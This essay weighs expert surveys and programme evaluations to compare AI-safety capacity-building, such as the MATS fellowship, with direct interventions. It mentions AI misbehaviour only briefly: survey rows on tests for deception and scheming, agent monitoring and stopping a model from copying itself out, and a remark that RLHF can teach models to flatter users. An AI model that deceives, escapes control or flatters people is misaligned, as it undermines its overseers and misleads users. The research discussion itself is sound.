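In a separate question, respondents rated whether different risks should get more or fewer resources, on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). AI-enabled human takeover, in which a small group uses AI to seize lasting power, had the highest average, +0.78, and 43 of 59 people wanted more resources for it. Misaligned AI takeover averaged −0.14, a very slight lean toward fewer resources that would have disappeared if eight people had each answered one step higher.

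Attendees who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards more resources for misaligned AI, while those who expected it later leaned substantially towards fewer, a difference the average does not show. This is consistent with Ord's argument that specific research is more urgent when the danger is near. But the item did not specify how the resources would be used, and a grant for misaligned AI could pay for a training course as easily as for an experiment. Splitting the results for the 14 sub-fields by the same dates would test the argument better. Attendees who expected AGI later may simply have been less worried. Earlier dates were associated with higher estimates of existential risk, but only weakly (a correlation of −0.25), so this explains little by itself.

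One critic publicly objected that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a cluster of views, told them to read memos by central figures in that cluster, and then presented their answers as what leaders of the field think. The critic guessed that this cluster represents about 30% of thinking on existential risk and AI safety. The survey's wording was also ambiguous. Some respondents probably wanted every field to grow, while others assumed a fixed budget and had to mark something down. From the second group, a negative score for misaligned AI might only mean that they thought something else needed the money more.

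The organiser who replied accepted that a meeting on existential risk selects for people with certain views. But attendees' votes soon replaced the organisers' choice of which memos to show first, and the most popular memos also argued for more attention to risks from aligned AI. The organiser did not have complete data but thought many attendees had probably answered the survey before they read the memos or saw the full agenda. A second critic named five groups that the cluster leaves out, including academic machine-learning researchers and campaigners for a pause in AI development. An attendee replied that about half of these groups were decently represented.

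The objection is most serious for the high score of AI-enabled takeover, since several popular memos had promoted that topic. The memos could also have affected the choice of sub-fields. Someone who has just read that a small group might seize power with perfectly obedient AI has a reason to choose policy over research on making AI obedient. The reply makes such influence less likely but does not rule it out. The organisers also acknowledged that publishing only the answers of people who consented may add another bias.

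Respondents to a survey on American national security also saw institutional problems, although their main worry was hostile misuse of AI, which 72% placed among the top three threats. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026), they thought the most significant gaps in defence were in speed of response, legal frameworks and coordination more than in technology. All three would count as capacity. This supports the importance of capacity-building but not its tractability, because spending on a large gap can still be a poor use of money if nobody knows how to close it.

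### What specialists would do with $10 million

The summit's attendees were offered technical research as a single option, but O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) divided it into 105 areas in *Expert Survey*. They invited 515 researchers, and 53 scored at least one area between December 2024 and March 2025. About half of those who gave their background were academics, and only one worked mainly for a government.

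Respondents rated their agreement with two statements about each area, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The first, on importance, was that solving the area's core problems and applying the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage. The second, on tractability, was that an extra $10 million or so over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied each area's average importance rating by its average tractability rating. The table shows the five areas with the highest products and three security areas that scored much lower.

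| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 |
| Tests for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.22 |
| Tests for deception, scheming and persuasion | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.19 |
| Monitoring of AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 |
| Tests of hacking ability | 4.50 | 4.25 | 19.13 |
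| Protecting model weights and keys | 4.50 | 3.25 | 14.63 |
| Access control and secure interfaces | 4.75 | 2.75 | 13.06 |
| Stopping a model from copying itself out | 4.00 | 2.75 | 11.00 |

Eight of the top ten areas concern preparing for dangerous capabilities. Six of these improve tests or measurements, one is the forecasting work, and one is monitoring agents. The tests are hard to classify. A scorer could count all eight areas as direct interventions because of their immediate use, or as capacity-building because of what remains afterwards.

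The rule suggested earlier, which sorts work by how much value it would keep if the named danger vanished, gives a more even division. Tests for weapons, tests of hacking ability and work to quantify cyber threats would lose much of their value, so they are closer to direct interventions. Forecasting new abilities, finding hidden ones and measuring how groups of AI systems behave would remain useful against many dangers, so they are closer to capacity-building. The first three average 19.1 and the second three 19.4. Deception tests and agent monitoring could belong to either group, depending on whether misaligned AI counts as one danger or many. Sorted this way, the survey shows no meaningful gap between the two kinds of work.

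The sample is also too small for a difference of 0.3 to mean much. Three people scored the importance of the forecasting area, and four scored its tractability. If one of the three had marked "agree" instead of "strongly agree", the area would have fallen from first to third. Respondents scored only areas they knew, so different people judged different areas, and an area could rank higher because its judges were more generous. Because the answers were anonymous, O'Brien and colleagues could not check whether people favoured their own work.

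The three security areas are among the clearest direct interventions on the list, because they prevent a model from being stolen or escaping. Their average importance is 4.4, close to the 4.6 of the three kinds of test in the table. Most of the gap between the two groups comes from tractability, which averages 2.9 for the security areas and 4.3 for the tests. The security areas need expensive engineering, and O'Brien and colleagues recommend larger, coordinated programmes over two to five years for much of this work. Specialists might have ranked these areas higher if the survey had assumed a budget of $100 million over five years. The survey's two-year limit would also work against a doctoral programme, because its first students would not have finished.

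The survey cannot show how specialists would rank such a programme, because O'Brien and colleagues left out governance and concentrated on work on or around the models. They recommended targeted talent programmes to funders, but classed them as an "enabler" and did not score them. Of the 31 respondents who prioritised preparing for dangerous capabilities, five wrote that the main obstacle was a lack of funding for top talent. Training more people would not remove that obstacle, as the comparison of courses and salaries showed. The memos at the summit instead described a shortage of talent rather than funding, which would make a stronger case for training.

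### Earlier surveys of goals and safeguards

An older survey, Rethink Priorities' *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*, was better designed for comparing capacity-building with direct interventions. In October and November 2022, the think tank sent the survey, which Open Philanthropy had commissioned, to 229 people it believed to be knowledgeable about AI governance aimed at the long-term future, and 107 replied. Respondents described the main plan by which they thought humanity could manage transformative AI, said how they would feel about funding going to each of 53 intermediate goals, and suggested goals of their own.

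An intermediate goal is more specific than "reduce existential AI accident risk" but less specific than a single intervention. The questionnaire gave two examples from global health, better or cheaper malaria vaccines and higher literacy in sub-Saharan Africa. The vaccine targets one disease, while literacy helps people deal with many problems, so the definition covers both direct and capacity-building goals. Respondents answered about all the goals on the same kind of scale, which avoids many of the problems of using separate groups of raters. However, they didn't have to stay within a budget, so a respondent could welcome funding for two goals and still think one of them ten times as useful as the other.

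Rethink Priorities shares a summary of the results with readers who agree to its policy on sharing the information further, so a public comparison has to rely on the survey's design and the organisers' public statements. In Hear This Idea's *Michael Aird on Strategies for Reducing AI Existential Risk* (2023), Aird, who helped run the survey, said respondents put a 50% chance on transformative AI arriving by roughly 2042. They therefore expected the danger later than the summit's attendees did, though the two surveys defined the milestone differently.

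The podcast also gave examples of intermediate goals, including better monitoring of large computing clusters worldwide and more government spending on security features in AI chips. Even these would be hard to classify as direct work or capacity-building. Monitoring could detect an illegal training run, which is direct, but it would also need inspectors and agreements between governments that could serve other purposes. Chip security features protect against particular kinds of theft or misuse, but the money might first go to training engineers. Anyone who sorted all 53 goals would have to make many such choices, and ideally would publish them with the averages.

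In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) asked 76 experts whether each of 27 safeguards that companies could adopt would effectively reduce four risks: disruption of critical sectors, harm to democratic processes, weapons of mass destruction, and bias and discrimination. About 41% of the experts worked in academia, 39% in the non-profit sector and 8% in industry. The study followed a survey by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), described in *New Survey*, in which 51 of 92 experts gave their views on safety practices for companies developing AGI. Uuk and colleagues wanted judgments about particular risks, with reasons.

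Respondents also chose their preferred combinations of up to ten measures. Eight measures did well both in these combinations and in the ratings for all four risks. For each of the eight, the table gives the lowest and highest share of experts, across the four risks, who agreed that it would work.

| Measure | Agreement across the four risks | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting incidents and sharing security information | 70–91% | Mostly capacity-building |
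| Risk assessments before release | 70–86% | Either |
| Outside audits of models before release | 62–87% | Either |
| Outside checks on a company's testing | 63–83% | Either |
| Protection for whistleblowers | 66–75% | Mostly capacity-building |
| Risk committees, risk officers and internal auditors | 59–79% | Mostly capacity-building |
| Limits that halt development or release | 51–78% | Direct |
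| Filtering of dangerous inputs and outputs | 51–84% | Direct |

For the risk where each measure had least support, between 59% and 70% of experts thought the capacity measures would work, against 51% for the two direct measures. The difference largely disappears for the risks where each had most support, and filtering, at 84%, scored higher than both whistleblower protection and internal risk structures. Support for filtering varied by 33 percentage points between risks, while support for whistleblower protection varied by only nine. Beckstead's distinction between broad and targeted work would predict this. A filter that recognises the genome of a virus can stop someone from making a weapon, but it does nothing for a job applicant whom a model treats unfairly.

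Uuk and colleagues chose the eight measures partly for high agreement across all four risks, which favours those that are broadly useful. A measure that was excellent against engineered viruses but irrelevant to the other risks would not have qualified. The rule makes sense for a regulator who has to deal with all four, but a scorer concerned only with extinction could reasonably drop the ratings for bias and discrimination and get a different list.

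Another weakness of the sorting is that "mostly capacity-building" here means capacity inside or between companies. Incident reports give regulators and developers knowledge for later decisions, and risk officers remain in place after any one danger has passed. But all 27 measures are actions for AI developers, so the list excludes projects such as a government course for inspectors or a new public research institute. The results therefore offer little guidance to a foundation deciding whether to fund such a project.

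The instructions probably helped the direct measures too. Respondents were told to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well and that competent regulators supervised it. In practice, somebody would first have to win support for the law and train the regulators. Suppose a filter would work 80% of the time under these conditions but is useless without a competent regulator, and there is a 50% chance that one will exist. The filter's real chance of working is then about 40%. A programme that raised the chance of a competent regulator to 75% would raise the filter's chance of working to 60%. Under the survey's assumptions, however, the filter gets credit for the full 80% and the programme gets none, which is the same problem as in the hypothetical table of priority scores at the start.

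### Why the largest survey does not settle the matter

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger survey, a three-round Delphi study of 272 experts run in late 2025. Repeating the rounds helps remove disagreements that come only from misunderstood definitions. The experts assessed 24 AI risks for 2025 to 2030, including how severe the harm would be, which groups and sectors were vulnerable, and who was responsible for acting.

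The experts rated dangerous AI capabilities and competitive dynamics as the most severe risks, at 3.49 on a scale from 1 to 5. In competitive dynamics, companies or states race to deploy AI and release unsafe systems. The experts gave dangerous capabilities a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe if organisations and governments took no new measures, and competitive dynamics a 16.6% chance. They put this chance at 10% or more for 18 of the 24 risks.

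These ratings cover importance but not tractability or neglectedness, so they give no reason to prefer one response to a risk over another. A funder who accepts that dangerous capabilities are the most severe risk could fund better filters, training for people to test models, or a campaign for a law.

The experts considered measures against the risks only as a single package of "pragmatic mitigations". With the package in place, they still gave five risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. Competitive dynamics was not one of the five, so they thought the package would lower its chance by at least 6.6 percentage points. If the package includes both rules for developers and better-staffed regulators, the study cannot show how much each contributes to that reduction. Each might also achieve very little without the other, as in the models where research and influence depend on each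 other.

The ratings of responsibility do not measure support for building institutions. The experts assigned the most responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. Saeri and colleagues defined responsibility by who is able to address a risk, who ought to, and whose failure to act would allow the harm. A government that is highly responsible on all three counts may still have to choose between banning a dangerous product and founding an agency.

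The study's definition of catastrophe also includes many events that humanity could recover from, unlike an existential catastrophe. An event qualifies if it causes more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses, a sum that is less than one per cent of the estimated cost of COVID-19 to the United States. Environmental harm and unemployment were among the five risks that stayed above 10%, but they might well rank lower on a list of existential risks.

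A similar panel could help more with the choice between capacity-building and direct interventions if it rated the measures separately. The experts could estimate how much a training programme, a new regulator and a technical safeguard would each lower the same risk for the same money, then repeat the exercise for two of them combined. The second set of estimates would show how much of a direct measure's value depends on people and institutions that are not yet funded.

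## What capacity-building programmes have achieved

Experts asked to estimate how much a training programme lowers a risk would naturally look to the record of past programmes. That record contains many accounts by participants of what a programme did for them, and some before-and-after counts. It contains almost no comparisons with similar people who did not take part, although these are the best way to find out what a programme changed.

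### What people say led them into the work

In 2020 and 2023, Coefficient Giving surveyed people who were working on global catastrophic risks or seemed likely to do so. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026), by a grantmaker on the team that ran the surveys, describes the results. Respondents included employees of AI companies, staff of technical and policy organisations, and promising people early in their careers. The 2023 sample was 329 people. One section asked respondents to name the four most important influences on their current career path, without giving them a list to choose from.

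| Influence | Respondents who named it | Share |
|---|---|---|
| University groups | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% |
| Effective altruism conferences | 38 | 12% |
| Writing by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early AI safety researcher | 37 | 11% |
| MacAskill's writing | 17 | 5% |
| Ord's writing | 12 | 4% |
| MATS, a research fellowship | 6 | 2% |

In all, 60% named at least one programme or organisation that the team was funding. MATS scored low partly because the answers mainly reflect 2020 to 2022, when the programme was new.

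The table counts credit more than once, because each person could name four influences and each influence got full credit for that person. Neel Nanda, for example, who now leads research at Google DeepMind, names influences including a Harry Potter fan novel by Yudkowsky, a summer camp, the effective altruism group at Cambridge, a call with 80,000 Hours and three internships. Nanda had nearly accepted a job in finance, so at least one of these probably made a difference. But each organisation could claim the whole career, and a funder who added up the claims would count it several times.

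The sample is also biased in the programmes' favour. Coefficient Giving found some respondents through capacity-building organisations, and people who knew who was asking may have thought first of projects it funded. People who joined a university group and then chose an unrelated career would not have received the survey. The 25% is therefore the share of people in the field who credit a university group, and it can't be used to estimate the share of group members who enter the field. It is reasonable evidence that these programmes reach people who later do the work, which is necessary for a high score but far from sufficient.

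### Results from a large fellowship

MATS pairs researchers with experienced mentors for 12 weeks in Berkeley or London. According to MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*, a web page updated in August 2026 or later, 631 people have taken part since late 2021 and have helped produce more than 220 papers. The page reports that 75% of alumni now work in AI alignment, transparency and security, but gives no method for this figure. An earlier recruitment notice, *Apply to MATS Summer 2026*, gave a figure of about 80% when there had been 446 fellows. Recent fellows have had less time to find jobs, which may explain the fall.

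*MATS alumni impact analysis* reports on a survey from early to mid-2024, to which 72 alumni of the first four MATS cohorts replied (a 46% response rate). It found that 78% thought their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS, and 8% thought MATS had made it much better. Because the 78% combines "possibly" and "probably", it doesn't show how many were fairly sure.

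In the third quarter of 2025, MATS (2026) surveyed 123 alumni about how the programme had helped them. They mentioned better research or technical skills 32 times, a stronger résumé 30 times, professional connections 24 times and a mentor's reference 21 times. MATS treats the survey as an upper bound on its effect, because successful alumni are more likely to reply. The difference between these benefits matters for a priority score because new skills add something to the field whoever gets the job, while a good reference may only put one applicant ahead of another who would have done the job equally well.

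### The comparison nobody has published

In *Do AI safety talent programmes work*, Laura Thomas-Walters (2026) audited 17 programmes, including MATS. None had published a comparison with rejected applicants or any other control group. Two gave a response rate for the survey behind their claims, and one gave its full cost per outcome. MATS was among the most open of the 17. In its own survey, however, 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend, and people that determined might well have entered the field without the programme.

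The value of a placement depends on whether the person would have found such a job without the programme, and whether the employer would have found someone equally good. To answer the first question, Thomas-Walters suggests that a programme compare applicants who scored just above and just below its cutoff, using public profiles to see which of them work full-time in AI safety 18 months later.

Comparing applicants on either side of the admission cutoff could help measure the effect of MATS. About 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 cohort, around 120 received offers, and about 63 were put on a waiting list. In an analysis by MATS (2026), application data explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of fellows, depending on the cohort. If applications predict performance this poorly, people just above and just below the cutoff are probably quite similar.

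Each week, MATS gives each fellow a $1,250 stipend and computing worth $2,000, which comes to $39,000 over 12 weeks. For 120 fellows, that is about $4.7 million, not counting housing, staff and mentors' time. The hypothetical calculation in the table assumes that 75% of them end up in the field.

| What would have happened without the fellowship | People added to the field | Stipend and computing per person added |
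|---|---|---|
| None of them would have entered | 90 | $52,000 |
| 60% of the 120 would have entered anyway | 18 | $260,000 |
| 60% would have entered anyway, and equally good applicants would have filled half of the other 18 jobs | 9 | $520,000 |

The published results are consistent with all three rows. Even $520,000 could be good value for a researcher who stays for 20 years, but a scorer who assumes the top row when the bottom one is true will overrate the programme tenfold. One cohort would be too small to show which row is correct. With 120 fellows and 63 people on the waiting list, a gap of 15 percentage points would have a margin of error of about 14 points, so several programmes would need to pool their data.

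Ryan Kidd, who directs MATS, replied that its main aim is to get talented people into the field sooner, whether or not they would have entered it eventually. In the 2024 survey, 10% of alumni said MATS had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and 14% said by one to six months. Kidd also opposed choosing fellows by lottery, because mentors volunteer their time and want to pick the strongest candidates. A programme can avoid that problem by later comparing its fellows with applicants who narrowly missed admission, which doesn't change whom it admits.

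Someone who works on another programme, ML4Good, raised a more serious objection. Three participants in a cohort of 15 may achieve more than the other 12 combined, and comparing applicants near the cutoff would leave those three out. Thomas-Walters answered that the strongest applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help. That is probably true of getting a job, but less so of founding an organisation. Marius Hobbhahn says that Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, would almost certainly not exist without MATS, because the founders got to know and trust one another there. This is a self-report, but he describes a specific mechanism, and one such organisation could be worth more than dozens of ordinary placements.

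### The size of the field

The latest count of people working on AI safety, from September 2025, estimates about 1,100 full-time equivalents, up from about 400 in 2022. About 600 are in technical research and 500 in policy, advocacy and other non-technical work. The count covers 70 technical and 45 non-technical organisations, with the relevant staff of each estimated largely from its website. It misses many academics and Chinese groups, and probably overcounts some centres where only part of the staff work on AI safety. It also includes about 20 people at MATS itself under technical research.

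A before-and-after count cannot show how much of the field's near-tripling in three years came from capacity-building. The growth is consistent with the programmes working, but ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and the public attention that followed would have drawn people in even without fellowships. Some of the rise may also come from the list becoming more thorough.

MATS's earlier figures imply that about 360 of its alumni worked in the field around the end of 2025, equal to a third of the total count. The figure is probably this high partly because MATS has become a main route into the field, partly because the count is too low, and partly because MATS defines the work more broadly than the count does.

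The count is more useful for judging what additional funding would achieve. A review of hiring that Thomas-Walters cites estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 fellows will finish research programmes in 2026, about twice as many people as the whole counted field had a year earlier. The same review found shortages of senior mentors, experienced managers, field-builders and grantmakers. Early fellowships may therefore have been excellent investments even if another hundred places for junior researchers would achieve little. A programme for experienced managers could deserve a high score because they are in short supply.

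### Whether fellowships mainly serve AI companies

There is some basis for the complaint in the 2026 summit survey that most fellowships act as internship programmes for AI companies. MATS draws some of its mentors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. All three have hired its alumni, which saves them money because MATS has already found, trained and vouched for these staff.

Few fellows seem to work directly on making AI more capable. One of the 72 alumni in MATS's 2024 survey did. A separate check of more than 600 alumni of nine fellowships found about 4.5% at leading AI companies outside the safety teams. That check was quick and relied on personal judgment, so the figure is rough.

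Most of the dispute is therefore about the safety teams. Their defenders argue that somebody has to make the most powerful models safer. They add that employees can test a model before release and get a safeguard built into it, while outsiders have to persuade the company first. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* accordingly lists Anthropic's safety teams alongside independent research groups. One commenter on the paper disagreed and welcomed the prospect that recent recruitment would bring the companies few new staff.

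The hardest cases are safety methods that also improve the product. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give answers that the raters prefer. This makes models more likely to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. It also made chatbots much easier to sell, which may have sped up the race between companies, and it can teach a model to flatter its users. Kidd acknowledges serious disagreement over whether the method has been good or bad for safety. A funder who thinks it did harm should give some company placements a negative value, so programmes would help by reporting company placements separately and listing the team each person joined.

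### A parliamentary group in Britain

One political example is the All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations, which two Cambridge students, Tildy Stokes and Natalie Jones, set up in October 2017 with help from the university's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. All-Party Parliamentary Groups are informal clubs of British MPs and peers with a shared interest and no formal powers. Sam Hilton, who later ran the group, described its history in August 2020 in a chapter of Cargill and John's (2021) *The Long View*.

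The group cost £38,000 from March 2019 to April 2020, mostly to employ the equivalent of one full-time worker. During that time it held 11 events, interviewed experts for an inquiry into long-term policymaking and advised civil servants. It also helped a peer, Lord Bird, draft a Future Generations Bill, which would require ministers and officials to take the long term into account. Its membership grew from 23 parliamentarians to 75, so the group spent about £730 per new member.

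This growth was roughly three times as fast as in the 17 months before the group had paid staff. But Brexit occupied Parliament for most of 2019, and much of the recruitment followed the December election, when newly elected MPs were looking for causes to take up. The number of MPs in the group rose from 16 to 35 within two months. Some might have joined even if volunteers had still been running the group.

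Hilton claims several changes in politics, with varying support:

- Labour and the Green Party promised a Future Generations Bill in their 2019 manifestos. Hilton treats this as a sign of growing interest, but also reports that the group tried to influence the manifestos further and failed.
- Members introduced versions of the bill in both houses, and more than 70 MPs and 40 peers expressed support for the campaign. It had not become law when Hilton wrote.
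- Speakers in Parliament used the phrase "future generations" about 2.5 times as often as before the group existed, including a 40% rise in the funded period. If both figures are right, use had already risen about 1.8-fold before the group had paid staff. Climate protests could account for much of that.
- The House of Lords agreed to set up a committee on risk assessment and risk management, which the group had requested. Hilton calls this its one significant success.

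The committee is the strongest evidence of the group's influence, because the group asked for something specific and got it. But it asked during the COVID-19 pandemic, when Parliament had an obvious reason to examine how the country prepares for disasters. An evaluator judging the group's influence would need to know who else had asked and what the peers who made the decision remember. Hilton expected the government to take the committee's advice seriously, since governments adopt about 40% of select committee recommendations, but ministers would have adopted some of those anyway.

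Other organisations claim the same achievements. *Pathways to Linking Science and Policy in the Field of Global Risk*, by Rios Rojas, Richards and Rhodes, quotes the Cambridge centre's submission to a national assessment of research, in which the centre takes credit for creating the parliamentary group and inspiring the campaign for the bill. Lord Bird had his own reasons for wanting the bill, and Wales already had a similar law. If the students, the centre and Bird were all necessary, each can honestly claim credit for the whole result, just as several organisations could claim credit for Nanda's career.

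The group was so cheap that a cost-benefit test is not very useful for judging it. The £38,000 would be justified if it lowered the chance of a global catastrophe by about 1 in 5 billion, counting only British lives, valuing each at Shulman and Thornley's $7 million, and not discounting. Almost any campaign that does no harm would pass this test, and no evidence could confirm or refute an effect that small. A funder would learn more by comparing the group with other uses of £38,000 in British politics.

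### Where the evidence stops

Several steps lie between a programme and a reduction in risk. For both the fellowship and the parliamentary group, the evidence becomes sparse at about the same step.

| Step | MATS | Parliamentary group |
|---|---|---|
| People take part | Counted: 631 participants | Counted: 75 members and 11 events |
| They do something they would not have done otherwise | Self-reports, with no comparison group | A committee and a bill, for which others also claim credit |
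| Developers or governments act on the result | More than 19,000 citations, mostly a sign of use by other researchers | No government action reported by August 2020 |
| The danger falls | Not measured | Not measured |

Some direct interventions have much better evidence than any fellowship. In September 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into Dimorphos, a small asteroid that orbits a larger one, to test whether an impact could change its course. Telescope observations showed that its orbit, which had taken nearly 12 hours, now took about half an hour less. This is a before-and-after comparison too, but a convincing one, because nothing else could have changed the orbit so suddenly. The test showed that the crucial step, changing an asteroid's course by hitting it, works, but not that anyone could deflect a much larger asteroid at short notice.

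The evidence for controls on synthetic DNA, a standard example of a direct intervention, is weaker. Jaime Yassif of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security charity, writes in Cargill and John's book that managing access to the tools for engineering organisms could, if successful, limit what malicious people can do. Testers can check whether a company fills a disguised order, but they cannot count the attackers who gave up or found another supplier. A scorer who marks fellowships down because nobody has measured their effect on existential risk should mark these controls down for the same reason.

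## Whether expert bias explains the gap

Without measured effects on existential risk, scorers have to rely on judgment. Their jobs, their colleagues and the form they fill in can distort that judgment, even if they answer honestly.

### Four possible sources of bias

Self-interest would lead people to favour the kind of work that employs them. Researchers would overrate research and organisers would overrate recruitment, so the effect on average scores depends on who answers. For example, if a panel had eight researchers and two organisers, and each added one point to their own kind of work, research would gain 0.8 points on average and recruitment would gain 0.2. This would create a gap of 0.6 points between objectives of equal merit. A panel with five of each would show no such gap, because both objectives would gain 0.5 points.

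Selection can bias a survey if its organisers invite people who already agree with each other, as critics of the 2026 summit survey alleged. The panel may then share an error whatever its members' jobs, and the error could favour either kind of work. Inviting more people from the same circle would make the survey's estimates more precise without correcting the error.

A preference for effects that are easy to picture or measure would usually favour direct interventions. Most people can imagine a spacecraft deflecting an asteroid, while the benefit of a training course depends on what its graduates do years later. But graduates are easy to count, so a funder who wants results within a year might prefer the course to negotiating a treaty against a particular weapon.

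A scoring form that credits each objective with reducing only one risk will lower the score of any capacity that helps with several. In the earlier hypothetical comparison, this limit alone raised the direct objective's lead from 1.2 times to 6 times. The experts may have judged everything correctly, so the remedy is to change the form rather than the experts.

A preference for vivid results and a form that covers only one risk would both tend to lower the scores of capacity-building, so they cannot explain why it came out ahead in the Global Priorities Project's recommendations, or in two of three cases on the early 80,000 Hours list. If bias produced those results, it was probably self-interest or selection. 80,000 Hours had an obvious interest, since it worked on both of its top-ranked causes. Self-interest is a weaker explanation for the Global Priorities Project, because its team of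 researchers abandoned a proposal for more research funding.

### How grant reviewers treat work close to their own

The best evidence on self-interest comes from medical research, where many experts score proposals and some results can be observed later. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) uses committees of working scientists to score grant applications. Li (2017), in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, found that committee members were better informed and more biased about projects in their own area.

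Li's 2013 draft, *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation*, covers almost 100,000 applications and treats a reviewer as related to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. Because scientists tend to cite good researchers, Li compared applicants at the same meeting who had been cited by equal numbers of reviewers but by different numbers of permanent committee members, who have more influence than temporary ones. Each additional related permanent member raised an applicant's chance of funding by 3.1% of its original level, about as much as improving the application by a quarter of a standard deviation would have.

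To separate knowledge from favouritism, Li also needed to measure the quality of the applications, including rejected ones. Many applicants had nearly finished the research they proposed and published it whether or not they won the grant, so Li could measure quality by counting citations to those papers. Better knowledge should help good applications and hurt bad ones, while favouritism should help both. An extra related permanent member raised the chance of a fundable score by nearly two percentage points for the best quarter of applications, but made no clear difference for the worst quarter. Knowledge alone should have lowered the worst quarter's chances, so favouritism probably offset that effect.

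Reviewers' knowledge of closely related work improved funding decisions slightly more than their favouritism harmed them. Excluding these reviewers would have lowered the average quality of funded projects by around 3%, according to the American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017). A foundation that barred AI safety researchers from scoring AI safety research could also end up funding weaker projects.

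That estimate leaves out people who never apply. In Love's *When the Experts Are Biased*, Li points out that researchers who expect bias against their field may put less effort into their research and applications. Someone planning a new training programme might likewise not propose it to funders with a reputation for preferring research, and then nobody would score it.

Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, found the opposite effect in an experiment at an American medical school. A call for ideas about hormone-related diseases drew 150 proposals. The school recruited 142 researchers, only some of them specialists in these diseases, and each scored 15 randomly chosen proposals from 1 to 10. They did not know who had written the proposals or who else was scoring them.

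Boudreau and colleagues measured closeness by comparing the subject keywords of each proposal with those of the evaluator's own publications. The most distant evaluators scored proposals 0.9 to 1.1 points higher than the closest evaluators did, depending on the statistical controls. Proposals were assigned to evaluators at random, so the difference cannot come from specialists having received worse proposals.

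Boudreau and colleagues think specialists score proposals in their own field lower because they notice more faults, and doubt that they are marking down rivals out of self-interest. Scores fell gradually as proposals came closer to the evaluator's field, with no sudden drop for the nearest competitors. Senior and junior evaluators behaved alike. Specialists also weren't especially hard on proposals that were both close to their field and highly novel, which should have threatened them most.

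The two studies differ in ways that could explain the opposite results. NIH reviewers know who the applicants are and discuss applications in a meeting, while the medical school's evaluators worked alone and did not see names. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* examines a third process, in which reviewers learned the applicant's name before they agreed to take part but did not discuss the application with each other. Experts were still harsher on work close to their own, as Krisch reports in *Tough Crowd*, so the names may not be the crucial difference. Perhaps specialists see more faults when they read alone but argue for their own field when they meet.

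Direct competition can also lower scores. Just One Giant Lab, an open-science community, asked applicants for its grants to review each other's projects. According to *Community review*, 65% of reviewers had a competing project, and they gave significantly lower scores than the other reviewers. Rivalry may not be the only reason, because applicants had to review several projects and knew less about them. *Non-Financial Conflicts of Interest in Academic Grant Evaluation* reports interviews with 98 people involved in French grant review, of whom 49 said they had experienced or suspected conflicts of interest over academic discipline, and 28 mentioned rivalry or cronyism.

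### How far these results carry over

Grant reviewers compare individual proposals, while the surveys of existential risk mostly compare types of work, so favouritism is probably more likely than rivalry in the surveys. Two fellowship programmes applying for the same grant each gain if the other gets a low score, but both gain if survey respondents say that fellowships in general deserve more money. Li's result is therefore a better guide to which way any self-interest would bias these surveys.

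The medical school experiment is more useful for judging the size of the bias, because it measured scores. A difference of 0.9 to 1.1 points on a scale from 1 to 10 is proportionally about the same as 0.4 to 0.5 points on a scale from 1 to 5. On the early 80,000 Hours list, the two leading capacity-building causes scored three points higher than global catastrophic risks in total across three criteria. A bias of this size on every criterion would account for 1.2 to 1.5 of those points, or at most half the gap. In the survey by O'Brien and colleagues, tests for dangerous capabilities scored 1.4 points higher on tractability than the security areas did, and the same bias would account for about a third of that difference.

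These comparisons are rough, and they use the size of the effect but not its direction. Boudreau and colleagues studied only medical researchers, so the difference between a machine-learning engineer and a political campaigner could be much larger. Still, these figures suggest that self-interest could reverse a near tie but would be unlikely to produce a wide lead on its own.

If people are harsher on work they know well, some surveys may have an unsuspected bias against respondents' own fields. A technical researcher who knows how many safety projects fail might rate technical research harshly and advocacy generously, because advocacy's failures are less familiar. This could have contributed to technical research ranking tenth at the summit, although attendees there chose priorities and did not score proposals.

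The experiment also bears on the preference for effects that are easy to picture. Boudreau and colleagues measured a proposal's novelty by the share of its pairs of subject keywords that had never appeared together in publications. The most novel proposals scored about 2.7 points lower than the least novel, a larger effect than closeness had. Nearly all of the drop came from the most novel fifth of proposals, while a little novelty raised scores. The researchers could not assign novelty at random, so the most novel ideas may really have been worse.

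If people who score existential-risk projects react in the same way, they will undervalue unfamiliar projects of both kinds. A fellowship modelled on ten earlier ones is familiar, while a new method of detecting engineered viruses may not be. Novelty would therefore lower a capacity-building project's score only if the project was unusual, such as an institution with no precedent.

### Who sits on the panel

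Expert panels in medicine show how much the choice of members can matter. RAND convened nine doctors to rate when surgery is appropriate for an abdominal aortic aneurysm, a dangerous swelling of the body's main artery. In *Effect of Panel Composition on Physician Ratings of Appropriateness*, Herrin, Etchason and colleagues (1997) compared the vascular surgeons' ratings with those of the other doctors. Across 782 descriptions of possible patients, the surgeons' ratings averaged 5.6 on a nine-point scale and the other doctors' 4.3. At those averages, replacing three of the other doctors with vascular surgeons would raise the panel's average rating by about 0.4 points without any new evidence about the operation.

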